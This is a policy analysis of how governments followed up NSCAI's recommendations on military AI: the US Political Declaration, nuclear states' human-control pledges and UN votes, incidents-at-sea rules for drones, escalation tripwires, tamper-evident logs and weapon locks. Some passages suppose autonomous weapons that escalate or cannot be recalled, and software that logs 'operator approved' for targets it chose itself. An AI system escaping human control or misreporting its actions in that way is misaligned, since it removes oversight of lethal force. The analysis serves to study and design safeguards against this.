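The war also no longer prevents contact between the two presidents. Trump met Putin twice during the war, and in Shenzhen they agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks without first settling the conflict. If that dialogue begins and AI is again missing from its agenda, the war will be a much weaker excuse than it was in 2022.

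## Standards with allies and commitments by other nuclear states

In its third recommendation, NSCAI asked the United States to agree with its allies on standards of practice for developing, testing and using AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. In its first, it sought the human-authority pledge from every nuclear-armed state, not only Russia and China. More than 50 countries have since endorsed a US declaration on military AI, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control in some form. However, none of the nine voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject in December 2025.

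### What the commission wanted from allies

The commission proposed building the standards from four existing texts: the 11 guiding principles that government experts agreed on at the United Nations in 2019, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and the commission's own recommended practices. It argued that agreement among allies would set norms for autonomous weapons and help make them safer.

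In the same talks, US officials would also encourage allies to invest in digital technology for their armed forces and warn them that joining a ban on autonomous weapons could hamper joint operations. Standards might help dissuade them, because a government whose voters are worried about such weapons could point to the standards instead of signing a treaty. But standards could also make allies more likely to sign one, because a government that has already promised to test its weapons and keep them under control would give up little by making those promises binding.

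### The Political Declaration

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is the closest equivalent to the allied standards. The department published the first version on 16 February 2023, during an international summit on military AI in the Netherlands. It had 12 proposals and called for "a responsible human chain of command and control" over AI-powered weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. One proposal called on states to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on using nuclear weapons.

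The revised version of November 2023 has 10 measures and omits the nuclear line. One possible reason is that very few of the endorsing states have nuclear weapons, so the line was irrelevant to most of them. Another is that Austria, Ireland, Malta and San Marino, which endorsed the new text, belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and they may have disliked a sentence that treats nuclear use as a decision a state is entitled to make. These reasons are only partly convincing, because dozens of governments accepted nearly the same sentence a year later in the outcome document of a summit in South Korea.

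The remaining measures are about running a military AI program carefully:

- Lawyers review weapons that use AI, and senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences.
- Developers use methods that others can audit, and give each system a clearly defined purpose.
- Armed forces test systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, and try to reduce unintended bias.
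- Engineers build in ways to detect unintended behavior and to switch off a system that shows it.

The last measure closely follows one of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which the commission had listed among its four starting points. The declaration doesn't credit the commission, and the overlap could come from both drawing on the same Pentagon documents. It counts as a parallel follow-up by the standard used for the other recommendations.

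Support for the declaration grew quickly at first. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reported 47 endorsements about two weeks later. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 by March 2024, when 161 participants from 60 countries met for two days and planned three working groups, to be led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

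The U.S. State Department's (2023) November list of endorsing states includes Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and most other US allies, though two NATO members, Norway and Poland, were not yet on it. Britain, France and the United States were the only nuclear-armed states to have endorsed the declaration by then. The commission had asked for standards among allies, so the declaration can answer that request without Russia and China. Their absence still limits what the declaration can do about escalation, since a war would probably involve at least one country that had never agreed to the standards.

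### Whether Washington still wants it

It is unclear whether the Trump administration still promotes the declaration. The best evidence is its opposition to common rules for military AI at the United Nations. In 2024 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, but a year later it voted against a similar one (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The later resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voting against it.

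*A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that American diplomats said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" and that letting the UN determine AI's future would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Neither complaint applies to the declaration, which is a voluntary text that the United States wrote, so the administration could support it without contradicting its position at the UN. But the 2025 resolution required little more than a three-day exchange of views in Geneva, and a government that objects to that may have little enthusiasm for the declaration's plenary and three working groups.

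The declaration also did not lead allies to oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 1 December 2025, the Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution that encouraged work toward negotiating such a treaty. The United States was the only NATO member to vote against it, and Poland and Türkiye abstained. Most allies evidently saw no conflict between endorsing American standards and working toward binding rules.

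No ally has yet had to choose between the two, because no treaty exists. A week-long UN conference on the subject ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to discuss new rules further within two years. Around 100 countries had backed regulation, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the legal advocacy group Lex International, called the outcome "pushing the can down the road". The commission wanted to persuade allies not to join a ban, but resistance from a few large arms producers has so far been enough to prevent one.

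### Britain, France and the United States

Britain published its commitment to human control of nuclear weapons before the United States did. Its defense AI strategy of June 2022 promised that, however the country used AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. In August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The US posture review, which contained its own version of the promise, became public only in October. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the American promise was the first among the five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, and that Britain and France adopted versions later that year. He may have been thinking of the classified review, which went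 to Congress in March.

In the joint paper, the three governments promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This rule is almost the same as the one in the US posture review, and both cover more of the launch process than the commission's. The word "sovereign" makes clear that each country keeps its own procedure.

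Nuclear launch procedures can differ a good deal. A British prime minister leaves sealed instructions for submarine commanders, and the decision in them may be months or years old when a commander acts on it, but people both make it and carry it out. A machine acting on the same instructions would also be following a human decision, so only the requirement of human involvement in "executing" rules it out. The British commitment of June 2022 covers only political control, so it would leave more room to argue that such a machine is allowed.

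On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the three allies had made a "clear and strong commitment" and that the United States would like to hear the same from Russia and China, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*, which relied on Reuters. He called the principle an important norm of responsible behavior and said a statement would be welcome among the five recognized nuclear powers. The commission had asked the government to "actively press" the other countries. An invitation at a press briefing is a mild form of pressure, though officials were also pressing China in private.

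The Trump administration has repeated the American promise at least twice. It did so in a joint statement with Britain and France in October 2025, and again in a national report for the NPT review conference in May 2026, which said that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The president rescinded and replaced Biden's directive on military AI weeks later, in June 2026, but the repeated promise makes it likely that the 2022 sentence is still US policy.

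### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Russia said in its report to the 2026 review conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's military and political leaders. The wording comes from an unofficial translation quoted by the Arms Control Association. This is the closest known Russian statement to the pledge, but it falls short of it because a "decisive role" in a whole field does not exclude a machine from any particular step. A Russian official could truthfully say the same of Perimeter, the Soviet backup launch system, provided that officers in the bunker still have a part in it.

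India's statement is simpler and much closer to what the commission wanted. In February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control." Pakistan, in a submission to the UN, noted that some states had publicly committed to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It said it supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan did not describe its own procedures, but it did endorse the South Korean summit document that contained the three-power wording.

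Pakistan's reference to other states' commitments gives some support to the commission's prediction that an American pledge could encourage others. But neither India nor Pakistan mentioned the commission, and there is no sign that American pressure led to their statements.

Israel and North Korea have made no known statement in favor of human control. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise how it would launch them. A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike to be launched automatically and immediately if an enemy attack endangers its command and control system. "Automatically" could mean that officers would carry out a prepared plan without waiting for further orders, and the law does not require a computer to decide. But North Korea is the only one of the nine nuclear states to have announced such a provision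 in law, and the pledge is meant to discourage this kind of arrangement.

The statements about human control cover only launches, so governments could keep their word and still face nuclear escalation from a conventional attack. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned that AI-guided conventional weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by striking nuclear sites, and wrote that India had made such an attack in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Indian officers denied at the time that they had hit a Pakistani site long associated with nuclear weapons.

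### The UN resolution

In July 2025 Mexico began consultations on the first General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

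The text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it the Assembly took four steps:

1. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons have been eliminated.
2. It urged nuclear-armed states that had not yet done so to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They were to put the policies into practice and, if national security allowed, tell other governments how.
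3. It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control.
4. It put the subject on the agenda for the following year.

The second step is very close to the commission's request to all nuclear-armed states, although the resolution does not mention the commission. The first is much broader than the pledge because it covers whole systems, including the early warning and communications equipment where the commission wanted AI to help. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, so "demands" has only political weight.

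All nine nuclear-armed states either opposed the resolution or abstained:

| State | Public position on human control | Vote on 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | Against |
| Britain | Human political control at all times, and the joint commitment of 2022 | Against |
| France | The joint commitment of 2022 | Against |
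| Russia | Human judgment "decisive" in the nuclear field (2026) | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons under human control (2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle of "meaningful human control" | Abstained |
| Israel | None known | Against |
| North Korea | None known | Against |

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the other votes against.

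Russia explained its position most fully, in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that the nuclear uses of AI should not be separated from wider questions of strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in the discussion. He also called the resolution premature, because governments share no definition of AI or of human control, and any commitment would be open to "varied interpretations". He was right that these definitions are missing, but the resolution asks governments to develop common understandings, so the lack of definitions is also a reason to adopt it.

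Britain, France and the United States gave as their reason, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), that the text did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their commitment to human control. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore research school. Pakistan objected that the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear states manage these systems and how much they disclose. India, Israel and North Korea spoke in the debate on 30 October but did not address the text.

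### Why a state with a pledge might vote no

The complaint about AI's benefits cannot fully explain the three Western votes, because other governments shared it and voted differently. Australia wanted more about the opportunities and voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, but abstained separately on a paragraph it thought exaggerated the risks. Japan abstained on the whole text, saying it needed a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The American dislike of UN rules on AI does not explain the British and French votes either, since neither country opposed the wider resolution on military AI.

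The joint commitment of 2022 covers only "actions critical to" nuclear decisions, and each government decides which actions are critical, whereas the General Assembly's resolution covers every part of the command system. Suppose a communications network uses AI to reroute messages around a damaged relay station without anyone approving each change. A government could say it is keeping its 2022 pledge because this is not a critical action. Under the resolution, it would have to argue that people still had "control and oversight" of the network. Such uses are unlikely to stay marginal. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who in March 2026 called AI "integral" to the command's mission.

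The request for information may also have worried them. To show how it puts human control into practice, a government might have to describe where people are involved in the launch process and how long they have to act, which would be useful to an enemy. This is a weak reason to reject the current text, which makes such reports voluntary and allows for national security. But the Assembly can make its requests stricter each year, so the concern applies more to later versions.

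Finally, a state can interpret or withdraw its own promise, but if it votes for a demand by 118 other countries, it accepts that they have some right to judge its nuclear procedures. RSIS thought the nuclear powers wanted to guard against this kind of expectation even in a text without legal force. Britain, France and the United States also reject the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so they have reason to be wary of rules on nuclear operations written mainly by states without nuclear weapons. Mexico tried to reassure them by not creating any new body or process. Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition during the negotiations and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back".

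A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government intends to automate its launch decisions. But voting against it hurt the United States diplomatically. The commission had wanted Washington to press every nuclear-armed state for a public statement. The resolution urged such statements and 118 countries supported it, but the United States voted against it, along with Russia and North Korea. The United States could have voted yes and explained how it understood the first paragraph, as Switzerland did with the passages it disliked.

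### What followed in 2026

The NPT review conference, which could have turned the separate national statements into a joint one, ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). AI in nuclear command was on the General Assembly's agenda again that autumn. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted on other nuclear texts in late October, but there is no known vote on a successor to Mexico's resolution.

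At the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states urged all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned against bringing AI into their command systems, ETV Bharat reported on 5 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

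## Incident rules, tripwires, verification and proliferation research

NSCAI also made four proposals about how autonomous weapons should behave and be built. The first two were that the United States, Russia and China agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems and on built-in stops against escalation. The last two called for research on verifying arms control and on preventing proliferation. Specialists have worked on the encounter rules since 2021, but the rules were still only an idea in March 2026.

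### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often bumped each other, and aircraft flew mock attacks on ships. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, described how a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex in May 1968 and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard. Four years later, on 25 May 1972, the two countries signed an agreement to prevent such incidents. The Federation of American Scientists summarized its main rules:

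- Ships keep clear of each other, and a ship that is watching another must not endanger it.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects toward the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges.
- Ships that maneuver near each other use international signals.
- Each country normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and delegations meet every year to review them.

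The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. It also left out encounters between submarines, at American insistence, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

Pedrozo, citing another article, reports that incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement took effect. Relations between the two countries were also improving, so the decline can't be credited to the rules alone. The October 1973 war in the Middle East is better evidence that the rules helped. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. But in 1988 Soviet warships broke the rules by deliberately bumping American ones in the Black Sea.

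The yearly reviews helped the agreement survive bad periods. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days near an American landing ship in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review planned for May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then treat the agreement as broken, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went to Moscow as planned but declined the extravagant social program. Three years later, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that Soviet harassment had stopped after American delegations raised it, and that the United States had changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers.

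American and Russian officers held another review in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). So the two navies already had a forum where they could have discussed autonomous ships when the commission published its proposal that March.

### Rules for uncrewed vessels

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted the 1972 agreement to autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in January 2021. The commission cited their paper for its own "international autonomous incidents agreement". Both men had consulted for the commission, as Scharre disclosed in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021).

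The commission thought states could not verify a ban on autonomous weapons because nobody can see a machine's code from outside. Other navies can, however, observe where a drone boat goes and how close it comes, so Horowitz and Scharre proposed rules about visible behavior, along with advance notice of deployments in disputed areas and perhaps a hotline between the armed forces. They also discussed markings that would show a system's degree of autonomy, areas closed to such systems, and a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires at them first.

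Take the two navies whose drone boats started a fight because one side's boats followed closely and the other's treated a fast approach from behind as an attack. Suppose a follower is 1,000 meters behind when the other boat turns away, and it speeds up until it is closing at 20 knots, about 10 meters per second. It will catch up in just over a minute and a half. An operator ashore would have to notice the alert, work out what was happening and intervene in that time. Under an incidents agreement, the encounter might go like this:

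1. The follower stays at least 2,000 meters away and broadcasts a signal that it is conducting surveillance.
2. When the other boat turns away, the follower speeds up only enough to keep its distance.
3. If it comes closer anyway, the other boat broadcasts a warning and alerts its operator, who now has more than three minutes if the closing speed is again 20 knots.
4. The operator's navy calls the follower's navy on the hotline.
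5. Neither boat fires unless the other fires first, and both navies bring their recordings to the next review.

The distances and speeds are invented, but they show that a simple distance rule can give people time to intervene, even if neither navy understands the other's software.

In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a specialist in undersea warfare, examined which parts of such an agreement a rival could check. He listed a vessel's position, speed, markings and broadcasts as verifiable, but did not think outsiders could readily tell whether a person was steering it remotely or when its software would open fire. The first three steps above are therefore easy to check, but a rival would have to take the promise not to shoot first on trust.

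A navy that believed the promise could also exploit it by ramming or capturing the boats. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, and China returned it a few days later. Still, losing an uncrewed boat is less serious than losing a crew, so its owner can wait with less risk. Waiting would be much more dangerous in a war. Shugart thought that in naval missile combat, the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win.

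Markings have a different weakness, because a government can lie about them. It might mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous to make rivals keep their distance. Horowitz and Scharre recognized that markings would work only if countries had strong reasons to use them honestly. They also warned that a marking that people trust but misunderstand could be worse than no marking.

Pedrozo opposed an incidents agreement between the United States and China, partly because it would cover only their navies. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag a cable that the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing. The cargo ships then stopped in front of the Impeccable, forcing it to brake hard. Rules for warships would not have applied to them. Uncrewed boats could make this problem worse. Shugart also thought outsiders might be unable to tell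 whether a state or a private contractor was running one. Pedrozo's other worry, that an agreement would flatter a much weaker Chinese navy, is out of date, because China had no aircraft carriers when he compared the two fleets and now has three.

The United States and China have had an agreement on maritime consultations since 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014, but dangerous incidents have continued. Shugart proposed building on these agreements in stages. The United States and its allies would first announce their own rules for uncrewed craft, then seek small changes through the existing talks with China, and finally seek a fuller agreement. That agreement would include common radio frequencies and a promise not to blind the sensors that uncrewed craft use to avoid collisions. Either side could suspend these measures at any time, but neither could suspend a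 ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

Shugart's study cited Horowitz and Scharre but not the commission, so it parallels the commission's work. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant that a charitable fund had made to CNAS to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. One participant in a workshop the grant helped fund believed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

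No government is known to have negotiated an agreement of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) still described it as something that could build on US-Chinese maritime talks. Those talks continue. In late May 2026, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command hosted Chinese officers in Honolulu (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026), where the two sides reviewed how they had applied the encounter rules, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*. The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September is for reporting accidents and sets no rules for how military systems should behave.

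### Automated escalation tripwires

The commission described its "automated escalation tripwires" in a single sentence. The three powers would build them into their systems to prevent automated escalation "in specific scenarios without human intervention", including nuclear use. The experts who met the commission's representatives in November 2020 had urged the same measure. The commission did not name any other scenarios or explain how a tripwire would work.

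On a drone, a tripwire could be a separate program that checks each action before the main software carries it out. It might block an attack if the target is a crewed ship, is on another country's territory or appears on a list of radars linked to nuclear forces. It could also stop a group of drones after its tenth attack in an hour. The drones would then send an officer their sensor images and the proposed action, and wait for a decision.

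Elsewhere in the chapter, the commission asked designers of American weapons to include, where feasible and necessary, points at which a person must review the system's status and authorize its next actions. These are similar to tripwires, but designers can place them at fixed stages of a mission, whereas a tripwire would stop the system only when a particular danger arises.

Someone must have the authority to release the stop. A ship's captain could respond within a minute but might not know that his government was negotiating a ceasefire. A minister would know but might be asleep when the request arrived. It would make sense to let captains release minor stops and leave decisions about attacking nuclear-related radars to national leaders. Each release should also cover only one action, or the first approval would switch off the tripwire for the rest of the battle. An officer who needs two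 minutes for each request can handle 30 an hour. If a swarm sends 200 in an hour, the navy needs seven officers, because a single officer could keep up only by approving requests without checking them properly.

Drones may also lose contact with their commanders. Horowitz and Scharre warned that leaders might agree to stop fighting but be unable to recall autonomous systems already operating. A tripwire based on a time limit would reduce this danger. For example, a drone could stop attacking after six hours and return to base unless it received a new authorization.

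An enemy that knew what triggered the tripwires could exploit them. It might put one sailor on each of its drone boats, move its missile launchers next to a protected radar or jam the radio link to block any release. Commanders would then want their weapons to keep fighting whenever they lost contact. But a tripwire that releases automatically during jamming would fail in the kind of battle where leaders most need it. An exception for self-defense seems more reasonable, although the software on the drone boats that fired on their followers also classified that fire as self-defense.

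A government would therefore prefer to keep the triggers secret. But a tripwire can reassure a rival only if the rival has heard of it, and even then the rival cannot verify that it exists. A drone that holds its fire looks the same from outside whether a tripwire stopped it, an officer stopped it, or it found no target. The owner could demonstrate the tripwire, but a software update could remove it the next day.

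A tripwire can still help its owner by stopping the owner's weapons from making a mistake that starts a wider war. It doesn't slow the enemy's weapons, which is probably why the commission wanted all three powers to agree on it. At the CNAS discussion in March 2021, Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research suggested maritime systems as good early candidates. There are fewer civilians at sea than in a city, and a machine has more room to stop safely.

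The Pentagon had a related rule before the commission existed. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required the weapons to complete an attack within the time their commander intended. If they could not, they had to stop or ask an operator before continuing. Under the 2023 US declaration on military AI, states should be able to switch off systems that show unintended behavior. A tripwire would also stop a weapon that was behaving as its designers intended. No agreement on tripwires among the three powers is publicly known, and the declaration their presidents issued in Shenzhen in November 2026 leaves out AI.

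### Records that inspectors could check

The commission's fourth recommendation was to develop ways to verify future arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify such agreements at present. It suggested that weapons produce "authenticatable records of operation", some of which foreign inspectors could check if a country suspected a violation.

The records would have to be tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors could detect any later change. A common method gives every record a fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the record and the previous fingerprint:

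fingerprint of record *n* = *H*(record *n*, fingerprint of record *n* − 1)

*H* is a public formula whose result, the fingerprint, changes completely if even one letter of the record changes. There is no known practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint. If someone edits what a drone recorded at 14:02, that fingerprint and all the later ones change. The drone's owner could give the other government the latest fingerprint every evening without revealing the records. If inspectors asked a month later what the drone did between 14:00 and 14:10, the owner would have to produce records that match the fingerprint. With a variation of the method, the owner could reveal only those ten minutes.

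A match proves that nobody has changed, removed or inserted records since the owner handed over the fingerprint, but not that the records were true to begin with. If the software writes "operator approved" whenever it selects a target by itself, the fingerprint will still match. The owner could also keep some weapons off the list, and if a drone sinks, the records it made since the last fingerprint may be lost.

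The other side could catch some lies by comparing the log with its own radar recordings, which could show, for example, that a boat was 300 meters away when the log put it at 2,000. But radar cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target, the fact most needed to verify an agreement on autonomous weapons. Logs would therefore be more useful for settling disputes under an incidents agreement than for enforcing a ban on such weapons.

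To trust the entries about human decisions, inspectors would have to trust the device that writes them. A government would be unlikely to accept a foreign device in its weapons, since the device might reveal their position or shut them down, and inspectors would have little reason to trust one that the government had built itself. American, Russian and international experts faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads between 1996 and 2002. They developed equipment that measured the radiation from a closed container and displayed only whether the measurements met agreed criteria, so inspectors would not learn the weapon's design. Governments never used the equipment for actual inspections.

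Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described this kind of solution at the CNAS event. A sniffer dog at an airport lets border agents check a suitcase without opening it, and software might similarly test whether another program obeys a rule without revealing the program to the inspector. A CSET report had just explored ways for inspectors to connect to weapon systems and check them. Toner said there were no great ways to do this yet, but she thought it was a promising technical problem for the coming years.

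Inspectors would not need to read every log. If a share *c* of a large fleet has broken the rules and inspectors check *n* logs at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*. With 60 checks, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching a country that cheats with 5 percent of its drones, but only a 45 percent chance if it cheats with 1 percent. They would need about 300 checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching the country that cheats with 1 percent. These figures assume honest records from every drone, so random checks can't solve the problems of false entries and hidden weapons.

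Proposals published in 2025 for verifying international agreements on AI mostly concern the training and use of very large models, which take place in data centers with thousands of specialized chips. Inspectors could count and monitor these chips, and check whether a data center had trained a model larger than an agreement allowed. These methods are much less helpful for a drone that recognizes ships, because its software can run on a small computer and its owner can copy it without leaving a visible trace.

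### Locks for autonomous weapons

The fifth recommendation concerned the spread of weapons to terrorists and other unauthorized users. The commission expected makeshift weapons built mainly from commercial parts to be particularly hard to control through regulation, and thought governments would need intelligence sharing and police work to keep terrorists from using them. It wanted more sophisticated weapons to have features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming them.

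Such a lock could work in two stages. When the drone starts, a protected chip checks its software for the manufacturer's digital signature and blocks any software without it. The drone then waits for a coded authorization from its owner, valid for one mission or one day. An armed group that captures the drone can't change the target list without breaking the signature, or fly a mission without a new code.

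The lock has to open reliably for its owner, even if an enemy is jamming the radio or has destroyed the headquarters that issues the codes. An army could give its units a supply of codes in advance, but anyone who captured a unit would get its codes too. A skilled opponent might remove the protected chip and reuse the motors, sensors and explosives with open-source software. A lock would therefore protect best against thieves who want to use a captured weapon quickly, and least against a government with a good laboratory.

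A seller that controls the codes on exported drones can keep the buyer from passing the weapons on, but it can also disable them in a war it disapproves of. Putin's complaint in November 2026 that someone abroad might shut down Russian systems applies to this kind of lock. Buyers who share his worry may prefer a supplier that doesn't install one.

### The nuclear precedent

The commission's model was the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The commission wrote that the United States had shared this technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and suggested that Washington might share similar protections for AI weapons with Russia and China. Toner made the claim more strongly at the CNAS event, saying that the Americans "just handed that to the Soviets".

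The precedent is weaker than these statements suggest. Neither the commission nor Toner cited a source for it. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, well before the date the commission gave. It is disputed whether the Soviet Union ever received more than the general idea. Telling a rival that such locks exist may encourage it to build its own. Handing over the designs would help it much more, but might also show it how to defeat American locks.

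Even the limited version offers some support for the commission's proposal. A government can recommend that weapons accept only signed software without revealing its own keys or code. Sharing the idea also does that government little harm, since a lock on a rival's weapon makes theft and unauthorized use less likely without making the weapon more powerful.

The comparison works less well for accidents caused by AI itself. The commission admitted that it did not know whether AI had an equivalent of the permissive action link, meaning a technology that would reduce accidental or unauthorized escalation without greatly improving the weapon's performance. Better testing, for example, might stop a drone from mistaking a fishing boat for a warship, but it would also make the drone better at finding warships. Horowitz and Scharre saw the same problem in sharing test methods and wrote that governments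 would have to weigh whether a rival's unreliable weapons were more dangerous than its effective ones. The commission wanted to decide case by case whether to share a technology. Its proposal is therefore easier to defend for locks than for anything that improves the AI.

### Research by the Defense and Energy Departments

The commission wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to lead the verification research and fund the work on proliferation. Some of the necessary skills already existed. From 2012 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a program on drone software that hackers could not easily take over, and Energy Department laboratories have long worked on verifying nuclear warheads. Both efforts began before the commission did, so neither can count as a follow-up.

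It is unclear whether either department has since funded what the commission asked for. Evidence may be in their budget requests, DARPA's research solicitations, federal contract notices or publications from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. A relevant project's title might not mention arms control or proliferation. Without a check of those records, even the grade "none found" would be unjustified.
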